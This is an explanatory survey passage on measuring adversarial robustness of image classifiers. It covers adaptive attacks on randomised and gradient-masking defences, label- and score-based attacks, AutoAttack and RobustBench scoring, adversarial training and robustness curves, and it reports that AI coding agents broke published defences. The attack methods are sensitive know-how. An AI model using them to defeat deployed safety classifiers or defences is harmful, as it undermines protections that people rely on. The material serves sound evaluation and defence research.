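Suppose the random part of each gradient is five times as long as the useful part and points in an unrelated direction. The cosine between a single gradient and the useful direction is then about 0.20. Averaging 40 draws shrinks the random part by √40, which raises the cosine to about 0.78. Each step takes 40 times as much computation, but it points roughly in the useful direction.

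One ICLR defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one, over more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Averaging over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0% at an L-infinity radius of 0.031. Another defence, ME-Net, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one version of it in the L-infinity norm, reducing accuracy to 35% with BPDA alone and to 15% when they also averaged over 40 random masks. Combining ME-Net with adversarial training gave 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone, probably because the attack used during training was too weak.

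An attack on a randomised defence has to average gradients over the randomness at each step, because averaging the finished perturbations from several failed attacks doesn't usually produce a successful one. The designers of Mixup Inference, a defence that blends the input with other images, averaged finished perturbations and measured an accuracy of about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient calculation and measured 43.9%, close to the undefended base model's 42.5%.

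Averaging gradients can also help against a classifier with no randomness. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss so jagged that its gradient is valid only in a tiny region. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the loss by averaging gradients at 20,000 random points near the image. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

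Randomness also makes it harder to define a successful attack. If a classifier gets an unaltered image wrong 5% of the time, submitting that image 50 times has a 92% chance of producing at least one error. Athalye and colleagues therefore also report a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong ten times out of ten. The 0% result for random resizing and padding met this standard.

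### Adaptive evaluation

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs after the defence is final, using full knowledge of how the defence works. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them, even though most had already undergone some kind of adaptive evaluation. Nearly all their image experiments use the L-infinity norm, so they offer no L2 figures to compare with those above.

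Their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. One defence trained many small classifiers and combined their outputs like an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy was 57% at an L-infinity radius of 0.031. The implementation passed each output through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and using the margin loss reduced accuracy to below 20%. Attacking each wrong class separately, with five restarts, and counting an attack as successful if it succeeded at any step reduced accuracy to below 5%.

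Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate this work, because for any fixed attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. AutoAttack had been run on four of the same thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that the team's own attacks broke completely. Copying an adaptive attack from an earlier paper has the same problem, because that attack was adapted to a different defence.

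Defences have continued to lose most of their apparent robustness under adaptive attacks. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy resolutions of the image. That year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr showed that it masked its gradients, and standard adaptive techniques removed most of its claimed L-infinity robustness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests simple defences for AI agents that read images of web pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against an adaptive attacker. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. Adversarial training is still the main exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly and doesn't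 protect against other kinds of perturbation.

AI agents may take over some of this work, since they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on published defences and on simplified versions written as exercises. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. The best single model it names, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%. The preprint (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts a defence as broken if L-infinity perturbations reduce its accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

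In the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of 51 real implementations running in a usable form and made 22 differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full attack broke 11. In some cases, the agent wrote a gradient that was technically nonzero but useless. When the gradients were masked, it never found the fix. Other failures had more to do with old software. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. These results are from the first half of 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, so the current success rate is probably much higher.

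### Attacks that use only labels or scores

Attacks that don't compute gradients can't fail because of bad gradients. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, while score-based attacks also use the logits or probabilities. Both were designed for black-box access, but they are also useful to an evaluator with full access to the model.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts far away from the original image and walks inward:

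1. Draw random pixel values until the classifier gives the resulting image a wrong label.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step toward the original.
4. Keep the new point if its label is wrong, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Adjust both step sizes and repeat from the second step.

The sideways steps let the attack move along the decision boundary to places where it can get closer to the original. The attack also uses their success rate to check the step size. Close up, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all sideways steps from a point on it should end at misclassified points. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to be nearly flat over that distance, and the attack shortens them. The search has converged when the steps toward the original shrink to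 zero.

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three gradient-based attacks on undefended networks, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. They reported median squared distances per pixel value. The table shows these distances as L2 norms, calculated assuming the usual input sizes for the three ImageNet networks.

| Network | Single gradient step | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack |
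|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.74 | 1.84 | 1.31 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The Boundary Attack found adversarial examples at shorter distances than the Carlini–Wagner attack did on every network except the MNIST one, though the Carlini–Wagner attack ran with its default settings. But the Boundary Attack typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries to converge on an ImageNet photograph, because most random steps achieve little.

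HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, makes better use of each label. In every round it does three things:

1. It uses bisection to find a point near the boundary, on the line between the original image and the current adversarial example.
2. It tries many small random steps from there, adds up the directions that give a wrong label and subtracts those that give the right one. The sum approximates the direction in which the boundary lies at right angles.
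3. It steps in that direction, into the misclassified region, and halves the step until the label is wrong. The next bisection then usually ends closer to the original.

A rough calculation shows how much the labels reveal. If the boundary is flat and the method averages B random directions in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between its estimate and the true direction is about

1/√(1 + πd/(2B)).

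For CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is 0.14 with 100 queries and 0.41 with 1,000, compared with typically about 0.02 for a single random direction. HopSkipJump usually starts with 100 queries per estimate and increases that number in proportion to the square root of the round number. The estimates therefore take about 8,600 queries over 25 rounds and 24,000 over 50, and the bisections add a small number more. Both totals are far lower than the Boundary Attack needs.

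*ADBA* (2024) saves queries in another way. It compares two directions by trying a step of the same length in each. If only one step changes the label, its direction is better, so the attack doesn't have to measure the exact distance to the boundary in either direction.

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce, Flammarion and Hein, also dates from 2019. It is a fixed-radius attack that uses scores and random search. The L2 version starts with a pattern of blocks spread over the image and scaled to length ε. At each step, it picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one and adds a new bump to the other. The bump is scaled so that the changed window has the combined squared length of the original two, which keeps the total length the same. If the windows had squared lengths of 0.01 and 0.03, for example, the perturbation in the changed window would have length √0.04 = 0.2.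 The attack keeps the change only if it raises the margin loss. The windows start large and shrink during the run.

Square Attack uses one query per step, and AutoAttack, which includes it as its only gradient-free attack, allows 5,000 queries per image. But if the attack receives only softmax probabilities that have rounded to 0 and 1, helpful and useless changes produce the same scores until the label flips. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the attack the logits.

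Neither kind of attack works well against a randomized classifier. A decision-based attack can keep a step that succeeded only by chance. The ME-Net paper reported that its defense withstood attacks of both kinds. Averaging over repeated queries helps, but it multiplies the number of queries needed.

### Diagnostic checks

The simplest way to check for a failing attack is to make the radius so large that a working attack must succeed. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which is an L2 distance of at most 0.5·√d, or 27.7 on CIFAR-10. At that radius, the ball around every image contains the same grey image, which the classifier gives only one label, so robust accuracy can't be above 10% with ten equally common classes. At a radius of √d, or 55.4, each ball contains every valid image, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the classifier always gives the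 same label.

The error-correcting-code defence failed the L-infinity version of this check. Its reported accuracy was nearly 40% at a radius of 0.5, where an attacker can make any image uniformly grey. The accuracy curve had stopped falling far too early, although the defence's designers took its fall as evidence against gradient masking. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because it shows only that the attack can find misclassified images somewhere. Those images may be far from the original, and the gradients near the original may still be useless.

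Another check is to vary the number of steps. Taking many steps should work at least as well as taking one, and adding more should never make the result worse, provided the attack keeps its best point. If robust accuracy is still falling as the steps increase, the attack hasn't converged. One defence, based on training several diverse networks, had a reported accuracy of 48% at an L-infinity radius of 0.01, measured using attacks with only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 10% with 250 steps and 7% with three restarts. A different attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image as the Boundary Attack does, eventually reduced it to 0%.

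An attack's result can stop changing as steps are added even when the classifier is not robust. When the gradient is exactly zero, as in defensive distillation, ten steps and ten thousand steps give the same result. The evaluator should also check that the loss rises during the attack.

The third check compares white-box and black-box attacks. If a black-box attack breaks images that a white-box attack missed, the white-box attack was too weak. A defence called thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones, had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but 67% under adversarial examples transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 30% with BPDA. Random sampling can expose the same kind of failure. If 100,000 random points in the ball include an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the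 gradients are probably masked.

If the black-box attack finds no new adversarial examples, how much that tells us depends on how strong the attack was. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't test a claim of 40% robust accuracy. HopSkipJump or Square Attack with a large query budget is a better test, at least for a classifier without randomness.

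A defence's robust accuracy can also be inflated without any signs of gradient masking. One of the thirteen defences used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class and predicted the class whose detector gave the highest score. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing wrong with its gradients and at first expected it to be robust. The mistake was in the attack's loss function, which rewarded raising the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack could do this by raising every detector's score equally, which would leave the prediction unchanged. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn and compared its score with the highest of the others, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

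## Robust accuracy at one radius and how classifiers score today

Most papers on L2 robustness report robust accuracy at a single radius, and most measure it with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that leaves the evaluator no settings to choose. Croce and Hein built it because researchers had been choosing and tuning attacks for their own defences, and often overestimated their robustness.

### How AutoAttack counts

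AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps;
- Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss, in 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits;
- the minimum-norm attack FAB, also aimed at nine classes for 100 steps each;
- the gradient-free Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

They run in this order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Robust accuracy counts only the images that survive all four.

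Robust accuracy under several attacks has to be counted image by image, because different attacks can break different images. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 6. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the average is also 60%, but only 40% of the images withstand both. Croce and colleagues list averaging over attacks among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

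The four attacks complement one another because they fail for different reasons. For example, large logits can make an attack fail if it uses cross-entropy but not if it uses the ratio loss, and Square Attack needs no gradients. The table shows two L-infinity defences from Croce and Hein's tests on which the attacks' results differ. One is the k-winners-take-all network, whose jagged loss makes most gradient attacks fail, and the other is a form of adversarial training by Wang and Zhang.

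| Robust accuracy under | k-winners-take-all | Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% | 59.09% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted ratio loss | 32.34% | 33.61% |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% | 31.19% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 64.22% |
| All four | 18.50% | 29.35% |

Square Attack was the strongest attack on the k-winners-take-all network, where FAB broke nothing, but it was the weakest on the other model, where FAB was the strongest. On both models, the ensemble broke about 2% more of the test images than its best member.

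Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, 43 trained for L-infinity robustness and six for L2. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable of AutoAttack's four attacks. It was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the largest gaps for the other three ranged from 59 to 89 points.

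For classifiers with a random component, Croce and Hein use a modified version of AutoAttack. It averages each Auto-PGD gradient over 20 random draws, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. This version omits FAB because FAB's examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different draw can make the classifier label them correctly again.

### The L2 results of 2020

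Engstrom's group supplied two of the six L2 models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. The other four came from the groups of Augustin, Rice, Rony and Ding. The radius is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as first reported | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin, CIFAR-10 | 91.08% | 73.27% | 72.91% | −0.36 |
| Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | 90.83% | 70.11% | 69.24% | −0.87 |
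| Rice, CIFAR-10 | 88.67% | 71.60% | 67.68% | −3.92 |
| Rony, CIFAR-10 | 89.05% | 67.60% | 66.44% | −1.16 |
| Ding, CIFAR-10 | 88.02% | 66.18% | 66.09% | −0.09 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | 55.3% | 35.09% | 28.3% | −6.79 |

The CIFAR-10 corrections average 1.3 points. For the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein attacked at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the average correction was 11.5 points and the median was 4.0. Nine of those models lost more than ten points.

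Much of this difference comes from the choice of defences. Several of the L-infinity defences distort their gradients, whereas all six L2 models use adversarial training. But the norm seems to matter too. Three of the groups that released L2 models also released CIFAR-10 models trained for L-infinity, and the correction was smaller for L2 in each case: 0.87 points against 4.04 for Engstrom, 3.92 against 4.58 for Rice, and 0.09 against 5.74 for Ding. That fits the earlier finding that L2 attacks on adversarially trained models depend little on step size or loss.

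ImageNet doesn't follow this pattern. Engstrom's L2 model lost 6.79 points there and the same group's L-infinity model lost 5.78.

On all six L2 models, targeted Auto-PGD alone gave exactly the same robust accuracy as the full ensemble, and the other three attacks broke no additional images. For an ordinary adversarially trained L2 model, those three are a safeguard in case the targeted attack misses something. An evaluator short of computing time could run the targeted attack first and lose little by stopping there.

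Square Attack would have been a poor substitute for the ensemble. On the models by Augustin, Engstrom, Rice and Ding, it left 77% to 83% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, 10 to 12 points above the ensemble's result. On ImageNet it left 46.6%, compared with 28.3% for the ensemble. A defence tested only with a gradient-free attack limited to 5,000 queries may therefore look much more robust than it is, even if nothing is wrong with its gradients.

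### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so robust accuracy on it differs by chance from robust accuracy on new images of the same kind. If the true value is p and the test has n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 0.7, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. About 95% of samples would give a result within two standard errors of p, which is 2.9 points for 1,000 images and 0.9 for 10,000.

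For example, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy for Engstrom's L-infinity ImageNet model on 1,000 images, while the RobustBench leaderboard, which Croce and colleagues compute on 5,000, lists 29.22%. Chance alone could produce that gap, but it could not easily explain the L2 model's drop from 35.09% to 28.3%, which is almost five standard errors.

When two classifiers are tested on the same images, the difference between their scores can be more reliable than either score, because the choice of images affects both. The standard error of the difference depends on how often the classifiers disagree. Suppose model A is ahead by 64 images out of 10,000. If only A withstands the attack on 332 images and only B does on 268, the standard error is about √600, or 24 images, and the lead is probably real. If the counts are 1,032 and 968, it is about √2,000, or 45 images, and the lead could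 easily be due to chance. Leaderboards show only the totals, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

A larger test set reduces sampling error, but it does nothing about a weak attack.

### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks published models by robust accuracy, with a separate leaderboard for each norm and dataset. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. The L2 leaderboard covers CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and lists 20 robust models, published between 2019 and 2024.

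Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. Otherwise an evaluator needs gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or a replacement gradient made for that defence.
- They give the same output every time they run. Randomness makes gradients noisy and changes what robust accuracy means.
- They don't run an optimisation loop while classifying, because computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or impractical.

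The conditions exclude some defences that might work, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias. They prefer a reliable ranking of fewer models, and say they will relax the conditions if a standard test for the excluded defences appears. An older site, RobustML, accepted any defence and relied on outsiders to attack the defences, but too few did.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that AutoAttack's estimate is accurate, so RobustBench also accepts results from stronger attacks. Its leaderboard ranks models by a "best known" column, which lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model. Some of these corrections are tiny. The MALT attack lowered the leading CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

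Some further attacks change the ranking. On RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a network with a neural differential equation attached scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made for the underlying network reduced this to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that the underlying network scores on its own. For the k-winners-take-all network, 30 restarts of Square Attack and one more run of Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

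The same thing happened at the top of the L2 leaderboard. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations of its internal features around their average. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls a MeanSparse network the most robust L2 model, with 87.28%, a figure from the AutoAttack column. The best known figure is 84.33%, slightly below the 84.97% of an ordinary network with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, running Auto-PGD with BPDA, which replaces a useless derivative with a usable one, also turned the apparent gain over the original network into a small loss.

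### Adversarial training with an L2 attack

High L2 scores come from adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in 2014 with single-step examples, and Madry and colleagues made it much more effective in 2017 by using PGD. Written for the L2 norm, the goal is

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

where θ stands for the network's parameters, E for the average over training images and L for the loss, usually cross-entropy. The inner maximum is the fixed-radius untargeted attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, applied to the attack's results. In practice, each training step works like this:

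1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Run a few steps of L2 PGD on each image against the current network.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to the one that training needs anyway, so it takes about eleven times the computation.

For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4), the inner maximum is reached by a perturbation of length ε that lowers the score by 5ε. The example point has a score of 1.0 and a two-class cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), of 0.31. Ordinary training could lower this loss by doubling every weight, which would double the score. With a training radius of 0.25, however, the worst-case score is −0.25 and the loss is 0.83. Doubling the weights would take the worst-case score to −0.5 and raise the loss to 0.97. Scaling up the weights lowers the worst-case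 loss only when the boundary is more than 0.25 away from the point, so training has to move the boundary.

The inner attack on a real network finds only an approximate maximum, so training can lower the loss either by making the network robust or by making that particular attack fail. The final measurement therefore needs a stronger attack.

Many recent models use a variant called TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, which minimises

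L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max_δ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

The first term rewards accuracy on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the predicted probabilities within the ball, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets its weight. A larger β usually lowers clean accuracy and increases robustness, but the increase continues only up to a point. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, raised β from 2 to 6 in L-infinity training on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and was 70.69% with β = 6.

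### More data and larger networks

The basic method has changed less since 2020 than the amount of data and computation it uses. The table shows L2 results at radius 0.5. Croce and colleagues list the results for the models by Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang and their colleagues, and the other two models are by Wu and colleagues. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a standard network. WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million parameters and WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into small patches and learns how they relate to each other.

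| Model | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | none | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| Gowal 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | real | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| Rebuffi 2021, PreActResNet-18 | 1 million generated | 90.33% | 75.86% |
| Rebuffi 2021, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million generated | 91.79% | 78.80% |
| Rebuffi 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 92.41% | 80.42% |
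| Rebuffi 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | real | 95.74% | 82.32% |
| Wang 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million generated | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| Wang 2023, WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| Wu 2025, ViT-B/2 | 50 million generated | 96.73% | 85.86% |
| Wu 2025, ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 97.00% | 86.06% |

Gowal's two networks have the same architecture, and the extra real images add six points of robust accuracy. Images generated by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures, bring a similar benefit. Rebuffi's smallest network, trained with a million generated images, is more robust than Gowal's far larger one without added data, though their training recipes also differ in other ways. WideResNet-28-10 gained almost five points with longer training and 50 million images from a better generator.

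Generated data mainly prevents overfitting. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a large network can learn to resist attacks on those without becoming robust on new ones. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT against L-infinity attacks with different mixes of real and generated images, then measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images alone and 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one. Removing the real images entirely barely changed it, to 73.56%. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% with real images alone to over 94% with generated data.

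Larger networks help too, but by less. Among Rebuffi's models with the same generated data, the largest scores 4.6 points higher than the smallest. In Wang's pair, a sevenfold increase in parameters adds 1.3 points. ViT-L/2 has 302 million parameters, 3.5 times as many as ViT-B/2, and scores 0.2 points higher. That difference is 20 test images, too few to rank the two models with any confidence.

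The type of network also seems to matter. With the same 50 million generated images and 2,000 passes through the training data, ViT-B/2 reached 85.40%, slightly more than WideResNet-70-16, with a third as many parameters. Wu and colleagues trained the ViTs with a different optimiser, Lion, but this seems to explain little of the lead, since switching WideResNet-28-10 to Lion raised its robust accuracy by only 0.11 points in an L-infinity check. Training the two ViTs three times as long added 0.4 to 0.5 points under L2.

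### Current scores on CIFAR-10 and their cost

ViT-L/2 has a robust accuracy of 86.06% and a clean accuracy of 97.00%, ahead of every best known result on the L2 leaderboard. The leaderboard's top model, Wang's WideResNet-70-16, has a robust accuracy of 84.97% and a clean accuracy of 95.54%. Wu and colleagues tested ViT-L/2 with AutoAttack but no adaptive attack, so their robust accuracy figure has had less scrutiny. The MeanSparse correction is a reason for some caution, though a plain transformer has no added component that would obviously mask its gradients.

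An undefended WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The best models of 2020 were already far more robust, and robustness has improved substantially since then. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is 22 points for Ding's model and 11 points for ViT-L/2. An attacker can still make the best model misclassify about one in nine of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

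Robust networks have usually been less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of the 20 L2 models on RobustBench was, on average, 3.5 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture, and 7.7 points below that of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which reaches 99.5%. For 98 L-infinity models, the gaps were 7.6 and 12.0 points.

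The comparison by architecture is inexact because, for 11 of the 20 L2 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related one. On the other nine, the average gap was 4.0 points. The gap also depends on the baseline. Wang's robust WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 95.16%, which is 0.4 points above the ordinary version on RobustBench and 0.8 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel takes from the literature. Wang's model was also trained on 50 million generated images, which neither ordinary network had. To isolate the effect of robust training on clean accuracy, someone would have to train both versions on the same data.

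Bunzel cites an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that some loss of accuracy is inherent in robustness. Geometry alone makes accuracy and robustness conflict only when two images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, because their midpoint then lies in both balls and the classifier can give it only one label. At ε = 0.5, the two images would differ by at most about 4.6 brightness steps per value if the difference were spread evenly. Such pairs should be rare in CIFAR-10, so most of the remaining loss probably comes from the difficulty of learning a robust classifier from limited data. The rise in clean accuracy from about 90% to 97% as data and networks grew supports this.

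### ImageNet and large pretrained models

On ImageNet, the reference point at radius 3 is still Engstrom's 2019 model, with 55.3% clean accuracy and 28.3% robust accuracy. RobustBench has no L2 leaderboard for ImageNet, so nobody maintains a record comparable to the one for CIFAR-10.

A modern network trained for the purpose would almost certainly do better. Under L-infinity at 4/255, where Croce and colleagues do keep an ImageNet leaderboard, Engstrom's model has a robust accuracy of 29.22% and a clean accuracy of 62.56%, while the leading model, a large transformer called Swin-L, has 59.68% and 78.62%. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes ImageNet models with redesigned first layers and a training scheme meant to improve robustness to L1 and L2 attacks not used in training.

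The robust entries on the L2 leaderboard are all convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, so they don't show how large pretrained models perform, including vision-language classifiers, which label an image by matching it to text. The available evidence suggests that pretraining without adversarial training gives little protection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on several measures of quality, found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%. It doesn't specify the norm for that result, so the figure can't be used as an L2 score. In L2, however, Rony and colleagues found adversarial examples for an undefended ImageNet network at an average distance of about 0.36. Pretraining would have to increase that distance roughly eightfold for a network to withstand attacks at radius 3 on most images.

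*Beyond Accuracy* used weaker attacks for its main results because ordinary models scored almost the same under AutoAttack. Weaker attacks make it possible to rank these models, but a model can rank higher merely because a weak attack missed its adversarial examples. Running AutoAttack at a smaller radius would also spread out the scores, without adding this error.

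## Robustness across all radii and the comparison of attacks

Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 counts an image whose nearest adversarial example is 0.51 away the same as one whose nearest is 5 away. A robustness curve shows the difference by plotting robust accuracy against the radius. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed the name in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. Other researchers call the same plot a security evaluation curve or a robustness–perturbation curve.

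### Building a curve from minimum distances

Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds these distances for two invented models on the same five images:

- model A: 0.3, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7;
- model B: 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8.

The table counts the images whose distance is greater than each radius.

| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
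| Model B | 5/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

At radius 0.5, model A withstands the attack on four images and model B on three. At radius 1, B still withstands it on two images and A on none. Someone could therefore make either model look better by choosing the radius.

The median distance is 0.6 for both models, while the mean is 0.56 for A and 0.78 for B, so averages don't settle which model is more robust. The mean equals the area under the curve because that area is made up of five strips, one per image, each one fifth high and running from zero to the image's distance. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any change adds nothing to the area.

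A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run, while a fixed-radius attack has to run many times. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) do this by bisecting on the radius separately for each image. With either kind of attack, the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one.

### How often the order changes

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences. Twelve reported results at a single radius, five reported results at a few radii, and five examined the radius extensively.

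They also prove that no finite list of radii is enough. For any two finite sets of radii with no member in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every radius in one set and the second is more robust at every radius in the other.

The ranking of real models can also change with the radius. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity attacks. At a radius of 1/255, ordinary adversarial training gave the best robust accuracy, 62%, against 57% for a network trained to minimise a provable bound on its loss. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 8%, against 27% for the network trained on the bound. The models' L2 robustness curves also crossed several times.

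A curve can also show that a defence fits one radius too closely. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, one training method produced curves that bent near the radius used in training. This could mean training had pushed the decision boundary only just past that radius.

But a curve doesn't show which radii matter. Risse and colleagues found that the closest two images of different classes in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images were 3.61 apart in the L2 norm. They treat that distance as the point where accuracy and robustness start to conflict. By the midpoint argument given earlier, the conflict starts at half that distance, about 1.8, which is still well above the usual radius of 0.5. The true label may change at a smaller distance, since an image can become ambiguous long before it turns into another image from the dataset.

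### Scoring an attack by area

Distances can also rank attacks, because a stronger attack gives a lower curve on the same model. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, first builds a best curve for each model by taking, for every image, the shortest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found. Let a be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the radius at which the best curve reaches zero. With both areas measured from 0 to ε₀, an attack's score on that model is

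(a·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a·ε₀ − area under the best curve).

An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, or 100%, and an attack that finds no adversarial example within ε₀ scores 0. The overall score is the average over models.

Suppose model A's five distances are the best known, so that ε₀ is 0.7 and the best area is 0.56. An attack finds a distance of 0.4 instead of 0.3 on the first image, matches the next three and fails on the last. Its area up to 0.7 is 0.58, and its score is 0.12/0.14, or 86%. The error of 0.1 on the first image lowers the score by 14 points, while the failure on the last has no effect because that image's best distance is already ε₀. On model B, where ε₀ is 1.8, the same error of 0.1 on one image would lower the score by only 2 points. A few very robust images therefore shrink the differences between scores, and a one-point difference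 does not correspond to a fixed difference in robust accuracy.

AttackBench covers 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. Each implementation has a budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It runs with its default settings, apart from a few changes to fit that budget. The models are five CIFAR-10 networks, tested on the full test set, and four ImageNet networks, tested on 5,000 images.

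A wrapper around each model counts the passes without changing the attack's code. Once the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish running but can't make progress. The wrapper also saves the best perturbation from the whole run, because some attacks return only their last one.

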